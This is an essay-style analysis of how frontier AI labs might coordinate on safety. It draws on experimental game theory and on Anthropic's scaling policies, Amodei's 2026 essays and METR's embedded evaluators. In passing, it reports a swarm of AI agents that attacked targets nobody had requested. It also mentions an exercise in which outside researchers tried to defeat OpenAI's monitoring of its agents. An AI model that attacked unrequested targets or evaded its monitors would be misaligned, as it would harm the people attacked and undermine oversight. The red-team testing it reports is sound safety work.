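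The reply is weaker when nobody can check whether labs really disagree about the danger. A lab's stated estimate of the danger is cheap talk, a claim that any lab can make and that binds nobody. A lab that plans to race can claim to be alarmed so that its rivals slow down, and a lab willing to pace can keep quiet for fear of looking weak. Rivals then have to guess which kind of lab they face. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that are unsure whether their rival is rational, and the outcome depends on how much they trust that it is. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria.

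## How do focal points work, and how strong are they?

Even if joint care is an equilibrium, a lab will choose it only if it expects the others to choose it too. People who cannot talk to each other sometimes still make the same choice because one option stands out and each expects the others to notice it. Since 1960, economists have found conditions under which this works well and others under which it quickly fails.

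### Meeting without a plan

Thomas Schelling set out the idea of focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. The wife needs to go where she expects her husband to go, and he will go there only if he expects her to. Both are therefore likely to end up somewhere obvious, such as the lost-and-found counter. Schelling wrote that each person needs a clue to "what the other expects him to be expected to do".

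Suppose two people lose each other in a store and both go to the same counter to wait. The counter is no better as a place to wait than anywhere else, but it works because both people notice it and each knows that the other will. A focal point is therefore an equilibrium selection device in the strict sense, meaning that it helps people coordinate on one equilibrium without changing the payoffs.

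Schelling also asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not agree on a time or place. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students said they would go to the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling explained in an interview with the Richmond Fed that most New England students in the 1950s attended single-sex colleges, so couples met in New York, where all their trains arrived at Grand Central. When he asked later students, they almost never gave that answer.

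A focal point depends on what people have in common, and it can stop working. A rule that seems obvious to people who have worked on AI safety together for years may mean little to a new company, or to one in another country.

### Sharp lines and vague standards

An option can stand out because it is the only one of its kind. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) showed pairs of people a pie with one red slice and the rest white, and paid them if both picked the same slice. About 20% more people picked the red slice when the pie had eleven slices instead of two.

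Precedent can also make an option stand out, whether or not it is a good one. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes games in which nine people each chose a number from 1 to 7. In the main version, players earned more if their number was close to the group's median and if that median was high, so they would all have earned the most by choosing 7. With three minor exceptions, every group settled within ten rounds on the outcome set by its first-round median. The labs may likewise keep using a weak safety test if it is their first shared practice.

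A sharp line stands out because it has no degrees. Schelling's example was poison gas. Two armies that want to limit a war but cannot negotiate can both recognise a rule of no gas at all. They have no way to agree on a rule of "some gas", because they would also have to agree on how much, where and in what circumstances.

"Adequate safety" has the same weakness as "some gas". Suppose Lab A tests a model itself for two weeks and releases it. Lab A may sincerely think this was adequate while Lab B thinks Lab A broke its word and trusts it less. A rule of "no release without an outside test" leaves less room for this, because every lab can agree on whether an outsider tested the model. The "keep left" sign works in the same way, and it would be useless if it told even well-meaning motorists only to drive on a suitable side.

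Labs that fall short of a sharp line also have no obvious place to stop. If one lab shortens an "adequate" test from six weeks to five, a rival can shorten its own to four without either clearly crossing a line. But if a lab skips an outside test altogether, its rivals can recognise that and respond.

The line is less sharp than it looks, because labs would still have to agree on who counts as an outsider, how long the test lasts and what happens if a model fails. A lab could technically comply by having a friendly tester examine the model for an afternoon. The rule also covers only release, while labs use their newest models internally first. And the rule that is easiest for everyone to recognise need not be the safest one, so a focal point can lead labs to agree on a test that achieves little.

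### How people find the same answer

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who answered open questions however they liked with people who tried to give the same answers as an unknown partner. When asked for a boy's name, 9% of the first group wrote "John", against 50% of those trying to match. When asked for a positive number, 11% of the first group wrote 7, their most common answer, while 40% of those trying to match wrote 1.

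The switch from 7 to 1 shows that players were not simply reporting their favourite number, since few people like 1 best. Because 1 is the first positive number, anyone looking for a rule that a stranger could also find is likely to arrive at it. Economists call it team reasoning when a player asks which rule would serve both players if both followed it. Other players guess what is likely to come to their partner's mind and choose that.

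The evidence is mixed on whether rivals coordinate better when they know each other well. *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant* (Gächter, Starmer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 308 officer candidates in the Swiss Army. Some tried to match a classmate with whom they had trained for four weeks, and others tried to match someone they had probably never met. In the first wave, 65% of those paired with classmates wrote the current year when asked for any year, against 48% of the others, but this advantage disappeared in the second wave. When all the candidates had to pick one of three slices of a pie, with equal pay for matching on any of them, knowing the partner lowered the chance of a match by 8 to 12 percentage points. The researchers had suggested beforehand that people who know each other may see more options as salient, which makes it harder to settle on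 one. The AI labs' leaders may therefore benefit less from their long acquaintance than it seems.

Having several famous options can also make coordination harder. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered students $5 for choosing the same name as a partner from a list of three. When the list was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the only city. When it was Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose Shanghai, and the rest divided almost evenly between the presidents. Two randomly chosen students would have matched about 47% of the time with the first list and 33% with the second, no better than chance.

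The students could see that Shanghai was the odd one out. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid other students to agree on which name was different, 92% chose it. In the matching game, the two famous presidents distracted students from the rule that would have worked, choosing the odd one out.

The labs may have a similar difficulty settling on a common standard, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a well-known safety framework that could serve as one. A neutral rule would be distinctive, but it would have to compete with these three prominent alternatives.

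### When the players are paid unequally

In all the matching games described so far, both players earned the same amount. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, also tested unequal payoffs. They asked pairs of players to choose X or Y without communicating. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two randomly chosen players would have matched 64% of the time.

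The economists then made a match on X worth $5 to one player and $6 to the other, and a match on Y worth the reverse. Only 33% of the players who would earn less from matching on X chose it, compared with 61% of those who would earn more. Although X was as noticeable as before, the chance of a match fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% that coin tosses would give.

One explanation is that players think about the money and forget the labels. Suppose Ann earns $6 from a match on Y and $5 from a match on X, and Ben earns the reverse. Ann thinks Ben will choose X, his favourite, with probability p. Choosing X then earns her 5p dollars on average and choosing Y earns her 6(1 − p), so she does better to give way and choose X if p is above 6/11, or about 55%. Ben reasons the same way and chooses Y, so they fail to match. If each instead expects the other to give way, both choose their own favourite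 and again fail to match. They match only if one of them reasons a step further than the other.

In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether people are more likely to follow a focal point when more money is at stake. Each of 288 students in Norwich made a single choice between A and B. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen participants would match.

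| Payment for a match | Equal pay | Unequal pay |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 each, or £0.50 and £0.60 | 75% | 50% |
| £5 each, or £5 and £6 | 72% | 50% |
| £15 each, or £15 and £18 | 96% | 50% |

Raising the stakes made the focal point stronger only when both players earned the same. With unequal pay, the students did as badly for £15 as for 50 pence. The sums are small, but the results don't support the hope that labs will find the obvious rule simply because the stakes are enormous.

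Rojo Arjona and colleagues found that making a focal point more prominent can partly offset the effect of conflicting interests. They also tested their pie in games where the two players had opposed interests, with payoffs for a match ranging from £10.10 and £10 to £15 and £6. Players chose the red slice less often than when their interests agreed, but adding white slices still raised the share by about the same 20%. Greater prominence mostly did not help when the slices also differed in how unequal the payoffs were or how much the two players earned in total. In a second experiment, each person played with all four sizes of pie. The number of slices then made no difference, but people chose the red slice more often overall. The researchers think that players who saw the point of the red slice in a large pie applied the idea to smaller ones. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on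 something contested if they first agree on something easy.

Equality also helps because people are more likely to ask what would be best for both players when the best outcome divides the gains more equally (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017, *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*).

These results do not apply directly to the choice between care and racing, because both labs in the two-lab payoff table prefer joint care. The labs may still disagree, however, about which form of care to adopt. A waiting period before each release would be hardest on a lab that releases often or urgently needs the income. A limit on the computing power used in training would be hardest on the lab with the largest data centres. Both labs might prefer either rule to a race, but each would prefer the rule that falls more heavily on its rival, just as Ann and Ben preferred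 different letters.

Delay costs some labs more than others. A delay of several months in 2026 would probably have hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, which were planning share sales, more than Google, which has other income. A rule that costs every lab about the same is therefore more likely to become focal than one that suits the leader. For example, the waiting period could depend on the size of the model, although adjusting it to equalize costs would make the rule less clear-cut.

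### The weakest link

Matching games reward two people for making the same choice. AI labs may be in a harder situation if the least careful one decides the result for everybody. The standard experiment on this is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned

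$0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60.

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 1.40 − 0.70 + 0.60, or $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns 0.20 − 0.70 + 0.60, or $0.10. Any outcome in which all players choose the same number is an equilibrium, because a player who alone goes higher has higher effort costs without raising the minimum, and a player who goes lower loses more from the lower minimum than they save on effort.

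The efficient choice was obvious, but groups of 14 to 16 people could not sustain it. According to Crawford, their choices were widely spread at first and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the players were choosing the lowest effort, and it was the most common choice in every group.

When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84% of the players chose 7 immediately and 96% did by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% of the players fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. The players understood the game, but they failed to sustain high effort because they doubted that the others would choose it.

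Pairs did much better when the same two people stayed together. With the same payoffs and the original cost of effort, 90% of players in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs after every round, choices showed no clear trend. A player with a fixed partner can choose a high number for a few rounds and wait for the partner to catch up. In a group of 15, this doesn't work as long as any of the other 14 players chooses a low number.

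The arithmetic of the five labs also applies here. Suppose for simplicity that everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does too and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70, so 7 pays more on average only if the chance that everyone else chooses it is above 50%. In a pair, a player needs to be more than 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. If the others decide independently, a player needs to be about 84% sure of each of them in a group of five and about 95% sure in a group of 15.

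This is somewhat encouraging for the frontier labs, since there are few of them and they face the same rivals repeatedly. But van Huyck and colleagues tested almost no group sizes between 2 and 14, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a group of five would behave more like a pair or a group of 14. Later results for groups of four are less encouraging.

### Two ways out of a bad equilibrium

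That later work, *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006), put people in groups of four as workers in a firm. Each worker chose an effort from 0 to 40 hours a week. Each hour cost the worker 5 units, and everyone received a bonus of 6 for each hour worked by the member who worked least. Most groups sank to a low effort in the first ten rounds. At these rates, a worker choosing between 0 and 40 hours should choose 40 only if the chance that all three colleagues will do so is above five in six.

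The economists then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14. Effort rose, but the largest increase worked no better than the smallest. If workers had responded only to the payoffs, a bonus of 14 should have persuaded far more of them than a bonus of 8 did. The increase seems to have mattered partly because everyone saw it at the same moment and could take it as a reason to try again. When the economists later cut the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

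By contrast, effort among Van Huyck and colleagues' players collapsed as soon as it became costly again. Group size probably explains part of the difference. Even when 96% of players choose the top number, a group of 15 is quite likely to include someone who does not, so many players may never have seen their whole group succeed. Choosing 7 when it is free also gives the others no evidence about what a player will do when it costs something. Brandts and Cooper's workers still paid for their effort while the bonus was high, so they learned that their colleagues were willing to pay for it too.

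For AI labs, a temporary reward might be a government contract or an insurance discount for labs that submit their models to outside tests. While it lasts, the reward changes the payoffs, so it is more than a selection device. Once it ends, the payoffs return to their earlier level and only the labs' expectations are different. Brandts and Cooper's results suggest that the reward need not be large, but every lab would have to know that the others had received it, and each would have to be seen bearing some of the cost.

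Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested another approach, which was to grow groups slowly. Groups that began with 12 members ended up at low effort, as earlier large groups had. Other groups began as pairs, which coordinate more easily, and slowly added people until they reached 12. Several of these kept a much higher effort than the groups that started large, though not all did. Growth helped only when newcomers had seen how the group behaved before they joined.

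Two or three labs could copy this by adopting a common test, keeping to it publicly for a year and then inviting others to join. Newcomers would then only have to trust a group that had already kept to the test. The approach is weaker for labs because people waiting to join Weber's groups could do no harm in the meantime, whereas a lab outside the agreement is already in the race. If the least careful lab decides the outcome, the founding labs' care would not remove the danger, and they would lose ground while they waited for the others.

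### From students to AI labs

Most of the participants were students playing for small sums. Van Huyck and colleagues studied Texas undergraduates, who could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session. Gächter and colleagues studied Swiss officer candidates, who behaved much like the students in earlier work. They matched well when pay was equal, but at close to chance when the most noticeable slice paid both players less than the other slices. This suggests that the results are not peculiar to undergraduates, but companies may still behave differently. Groups often decide differently from individuals, and a lab's decision passes through executives, lawyers and investors who may disagree.

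Some differences make the labs' task easier. The students could not talk in any of these games, while labs can make public statements or follow a government's recommendation. Labs can also hire people to study their rivals and can write down their own plans in detail. A few well-informed companies may therefore have less trouble than a bad outcome in the simplest of these games suggests.

Labs would also find coordination harder because they have less information than the players did. The experimenters announced the group's lowest effort after every round, so players knew at once whether everyone had held to a high number, whereas a lab may not learn for months that a rival cut its testing short. The players also knew the payoff table and knew that everyone else had the same one. Labs disagree about how dangerous AI is and can only guess how much delay would hurt their rivals. Even with better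 information, large groups of players failed to coordinate on a high number.

The players in these games could also fail and try again. Fixed pairs needed several rounds to reach the top, and the workers in Brandts and Cooper's firms recovered after ten poor rounds because each one cost them only a little money. A lab that is careful while its rivals race may lose its lead for good, and if the danger is as serious as many of the labs' own leaders believe, a single failure to coordinate could leave no chance to try again.

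## Can one lab's public commitment move the others?

Unlike the players in most of these experiments, AI labs can talk to each other. A lab's simplest option is to announce that it will take some precaution whatever its rivals decide. Anthropic has made the best-known announcements of this kind, so most of the evidence on whether rivals respond comes from its record between September 2023 and December 2026.

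### Why a rival might not believe a promise

A bare announcement is cheap talk because it binds nobody. Joseph Farrell argued in *Communication, Coordination and Nash Equilibrium* (1988) that cheap talk can still select an equilibrium if the speaker would want to keep its word once believed. The two-lab payoff table meets this condition. If Lab B promises to be careful and Lab A believes it, Lab A will be careful too. Lab B then gets 9 by keeping its promise and 8 by breaking it.

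Robert Aumann objected in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a promise gives the listener no information if the speaker wants to be believed whatever it plans to do. His example was a stag hunt with payoffs much like those in the labs' table. Suppose Lab B doubts that anyone will trust it and has decided to race. It will get 8 if Lab A is careful and 5 if Lab A races, so it wants Lab A to be careful and will make the same promise as a lab that means it. The promise therefore gives Lab A no reason to change its estimate of whether Lab B will be careful.

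The effect of a promise therefore depends on how many labs would bluff. Suppose Lab A will be careful only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that Lab B plans to be careful, and it currently puts that chance at 60%. Lab B then promises to be careful. If every lab that planned to race would make the same promise, Lab A's estimate stays at 60%. If half of them would, it rises to exactly 75%, and if a quarter would, it rises to about 86%. So the promise changes what Lab A does only if Lab A thinks most racing labs would be too honest, or too worried about exposure, to make it.

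### What happened when players could talk

Early experiments favoured Farrell. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, 1992) used a stag hunt in which the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did. Pairs almost never reached the better equilibrium without messages, but they did so about half the time when one player could announce a choice beforehand, and about nine times in ten when both could. But Aumann's objection did not apply to this game, because a player who meant to play safe gained nothing by misleading the partner.

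Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, reproduced this pattern and then changed the payoffs so that every player, including one who meant to play safe, earned more if the partner took the risk. Messages then helped much less, as Aumann had predicted. Charness (2000), however, found in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that a message from one player still greatly increased cooperation in a game where Aumann's objection applied. But the message helped much less when senders had to choose their action before writing it. People seem to trust a promise more when the speaker has yet to decide, perhaps because making the promise can influence the decision.

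Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The Effects of Costless Pre-play Communication*, added messages to the games in which van Huyck and colleagues had seen large groups fail to coordinate. Groups that could announce their intended numbers moved much closer to the best outcome. This is encouraging, but messages are easier to trust in the weakest-link game than among labs. A player who plans to choose 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others choose and so has no motive to deceive them, whereas a lab that plans to race earns more if the others hold back, which gives it a reason to mislead them.

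The labs' payoffs are the kind that made messages least reliable for Clark and colleagues, although Charness's players cooperated under similar payoffs. The experiments involved small sums and no lasting reputations. A company that breaks a public promise can lose staff and customers, so its promises are somewhat more credible than a student's message.

### Steps that cost something

A lab can also back its promise with a sacrifice that would not be worthwhile if it were bluffing. In the payoff table, a lab that races gets at least 5. A successful bluff brings 8, a gain of at most 3. A lab that keeps its promise and is believed gets 9, a gain of 4. Suppose Lab B publicly gives up something worth 3.5 before either lab acts. If it then races, it ends up with at most 4.5, less than the 5 it could have guaranteed by racing without the sacrifice. If it is careful and Lab A is too, it ends up with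 5.5. Lab A can therefore infer that Lab B means to be careful.

Earning trust this way uses up most of the gain. Inspection preserves more of it. Suppose an inspector catches four out of five cheating labs early enough for the rival to start racing too. A bluff is then worth only 0.6 on average, so a much smaller sacrifice is enough to rule it out. Lab A also risks less, because a cheating rival would usually leave it with 5 instead of 2. It needs to be only 37.5% sure that Lab B won't cheat, down from 75%. An inspector who reports too late for the rival to respond provides none of this protection.

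A promise that everyone believes has less effect when there are many labs. With two labs, one such promise is enough, because the other lab's best response is to take care too. With five, each of the other four labs still faces three uncertain rivals. Taking care is its best choice only if it is about 91% sure that each of them will do so, compared with 93% without the promise. One lab's pledge is therefore useful mainly if it prompts other labs to do the same.

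### The Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped the commitment would move other labs. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then promises. If a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready.

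The company wanted its policy to influence its rivals as well as itself. It hoped they would publish similar policies and compete to have better safeguards, which it calls a "race to the top". It also hoped other companies and governments would act together when AI reached the danger levels in the policy.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic's promises to pause were always conditional in principle. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, allowed it to do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also say that many readers thought the promises were binding and that Anthropic did not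 correct them.

The exit made the promise easier to keep and to believe, but less informative. A rival that believed a promise with no exit would learn that Anthropic would be careful even at a payoff of 2. With the exit, the rival learns only that Anthropic would rather not race first.

Anthropic kept the part of its promise that it says it could carry out alone at a reasonable cost. In May 2025 it switched on its third level of safeguards, including automatic filters that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic dropped the more demanding part, a commitment to pause even if rivals carried on, before it ever had to pause.

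### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026, separates what the company would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger safeguards became recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The developer that pauses is the lab that gets 2 in the payoff table. Anthropic also claims that the public would be worse off, which is harder to establish because it depends on Anthropic's models being safer than those that would replace them.

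The company acknowledged in the same passage that this situation had "not yet arisen". It changed the promise because it expected either to break it or to suffer for keeping it, so nobody learned whether the company would have kept the promise.

Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had found its danger levels far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that better models were available before it finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the company thought some of the highest safeguards might be impossible without government help.

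The ambiguity is a serious problem for any commitment meant to influence rivals. Schelling's rule of "no gas" worked because both armies could see a violation. If Anthropic itself could not tell whether a model had crossed its line, OpenAI could hardly treat the crossing as a signal to slow down. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to find that a model had reached the next level, because that finding would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause.

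Anthropic's new policy contains some firm promises, such as keeping the safeguards already in place, and a public list of safety goals that the company grades itself on. It also requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic still promises to do more if competitors do. In April it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This does not commit it to pausing, so the clarification gives rivals no reason to expect a pause.

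Anthropic revised the policy four times in its first two and a half years, then four more times between April and July 2026. Some of these later changes were small, but frequent revision makes it harder for a rival to base its own plans on the text.

Anthropic lost some trust because of the change. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its promise to pause look more binding than it was, and they think its new commitments may be harder to believe as a result. In their view, whether it regains that trust depends on how well it keeps to the new policy.

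Williams and Freund were also troubled at first by the loss of the pause, but came to see the update more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exit when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last, because the exit would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

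An honest withdrawal still does damage, though they are right that it is better than a promise nobody intends to keep. Many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that these companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Every other lab also learned from the withdrawal that the company best known for caution did not think it workable for one lab to be cautious alone. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

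Complaints about the dropped promise could make future promises stronger, because labs would lose more by breaking them. In the payoff table, a lab that has promised care and finds its rival racing gains 3 by racing too. It will keep its promise only if the losses in staff, customers and public trust from breaking it outweigh that gain. The same penalty also discourages labs from making promises, since a lab that never promised to pause can't be criticized for dropping the promise.

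### The statement of July and the essay of September

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, avoided the risk that one company would be alone in its promise, because no single company was promising anything.

The statement helped make a shared concern common knowledge, but it also helped make it common knowledge that no lab would stop alone. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A lab reading this learned that its rivals also wanted a slower race but did not expect anyone to go first. In a stag hunt, the belief that no one will go first is enough to keep everyone racing. John Schulman, by contrast, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

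On 12 September, one lab's leader tried to move the others with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) argued that the labs had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. One reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

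Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each lab would give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them.

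Anthropic promised to take only the first step alone, and asked governments to require other labs to match it. This made the promise much easier to keep than the old one. A lab that admits evaluators while its rivals refuse may lose some secrecy, but it does not fall behind as a lab that pauses does. Evaluators make it possible to check a promise of restraint, but they do not slow anything down themselves, and in September no lab had yet made a promise precise enough to check.

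According to Berkowitz, the replies came the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed ninety minutes later that the labs needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Altman went further than Musk and Hassabis, who endorsed the argument in their replies without committing their companies to a particular step. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that the company did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

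All four leaders could see each other receive these public messages, so the messages came closer to common knowledge than private assurances would have. They were also cheap talk of the kind Aumann had in mind, because a lab that intended to keep racing would still have had good reason to praise a rival's plan to slow down.

### What Anthropic's evaluators could report

Within a week of making its promise, Anthropic acted on it by announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company wrote that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

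On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now had company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors did. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls within them.

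The arrangement faced its first real test on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

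The evidence that would best reassure a rival about Anthropic's pace may also help the rival catch up. An embedded evaluator could avoid this problem by sharing only its verdict with the rival, but the verdict is useful only if the rival trusts the evaluator to be independent. METR also noted that much of the evidence could be read in several ways, which would make a clear verdict on a lab's pace difficult even with full access.

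METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also came out on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had earlier found this kind of judgement hard to make about itself, and METR, which had less to lose from an unwelcome answer, was able to make it publicly.

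Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such independence can last. He points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are there because the government requires it. He expects evaluators to be paid far less than the employees they work beside, and so to end up applying for jobs at the company they are checking. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

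METR's published disagreements count against this, but they cover only a few months, and the pressure Karpf describes would build slowly. METR also had its own money, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Karpf's concern applies more strongly to Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic can also withdraw the access it chose to give. It set a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

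Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic had already taken some voluntary first steps towards following it. By then he was relying on legislation for much of what the pledge alone could not do.

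### What rivals copied and what they praised

The November essay also contains Amodei's fullest account of how the race to the top works. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

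If this is right, the mechanism changes payoffs as well as expectations. Suppose a careless lab loses staff whose work is worth 1 in the two-lab table, so that racing against a careful rival brings 7 instead of 8. The other lab then needs to be only 60% sure that its rival will be careful, down from 75%, to choose care itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, likes the idea but suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

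The strongest evidence for the race to the top is the spread of written safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic also says some companies have adopted biological weapons filters similar to its own.

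Labs copied their rivals in publishing a safety framework more readily than in adopting the strictest safeguards, and the frameworks vary a good deal in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. If the labs had been competing to match each other's best safeguards, this gap should have been much smaller two years after the race began.

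Embedded evaluators had spread less far by early December 2026. The closest equivalent at OpenAI that METR lists is a three-week exercise, which METR reported on 22 October. One METR employee and one from the research organisation Redwood Research tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and they found several new weaknesses. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. These exercises provide outside scrutiny, but they are much narrower than permanent access for a team. The leading companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators, so it will be hard to credit any later adoption to Anthropic's example alone.

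### Imitation or a common cause?

It is also hard to tell whether one lab's framework led others to publish theirs, because the labs may all have been responding to something else. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting responsible scaling policies as a general idea within a week of Anthropic's announcement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Nine of the eleven companies that followed Anthropic published their frameworks after that summit.

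A promise to governments does not fully explain why companies published frameworks, because not every company kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that signed but had still not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic also had some influence on the summit, since governments could ask for frameworks partly because a working example already existed. Anthropic says its policy also helped inform later laws in California, New York and the European Union. One lab's example may therefore move the others mainly by giving governments something concrete to ask for.

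The order of events in 2026 also suggests a common cause. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal AI agents, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment began in February, seven months before Amodei's essay. The day before the essay appeared, Altman said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The delay cannot have been a reply to Amodei, and because delaying a share sale is costly, it is better evidence of intent than anything the leaders posted on the Saturday.

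All the labs had seen the same incident, and the Associated Press linked the new consensus to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned publicly about the danger. Members of Congress were demanding action before the midterm elections. But the essay is probably why four rivals spoke on the same day about the same proposal. It gave them a focal point, which helps with coordination even if all four were already inclined to agree.

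Imitation would be easier to identify if rivals copied a burdensome commitment that no government had requested and no shared event explained. The promise to pause would have been the best candidate. Some rivals adopted versions of it in their frameworks, but no lab had to act on such a promise before Anthropic withdrew its own.

### A pledge that suits the leader

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their statements would look like "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Karpf, who accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". When the company made the proposals, it was ahead, profitable, and not worried enough to delay its share sale. It was also asking the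 government to require others to do the testing it already did.

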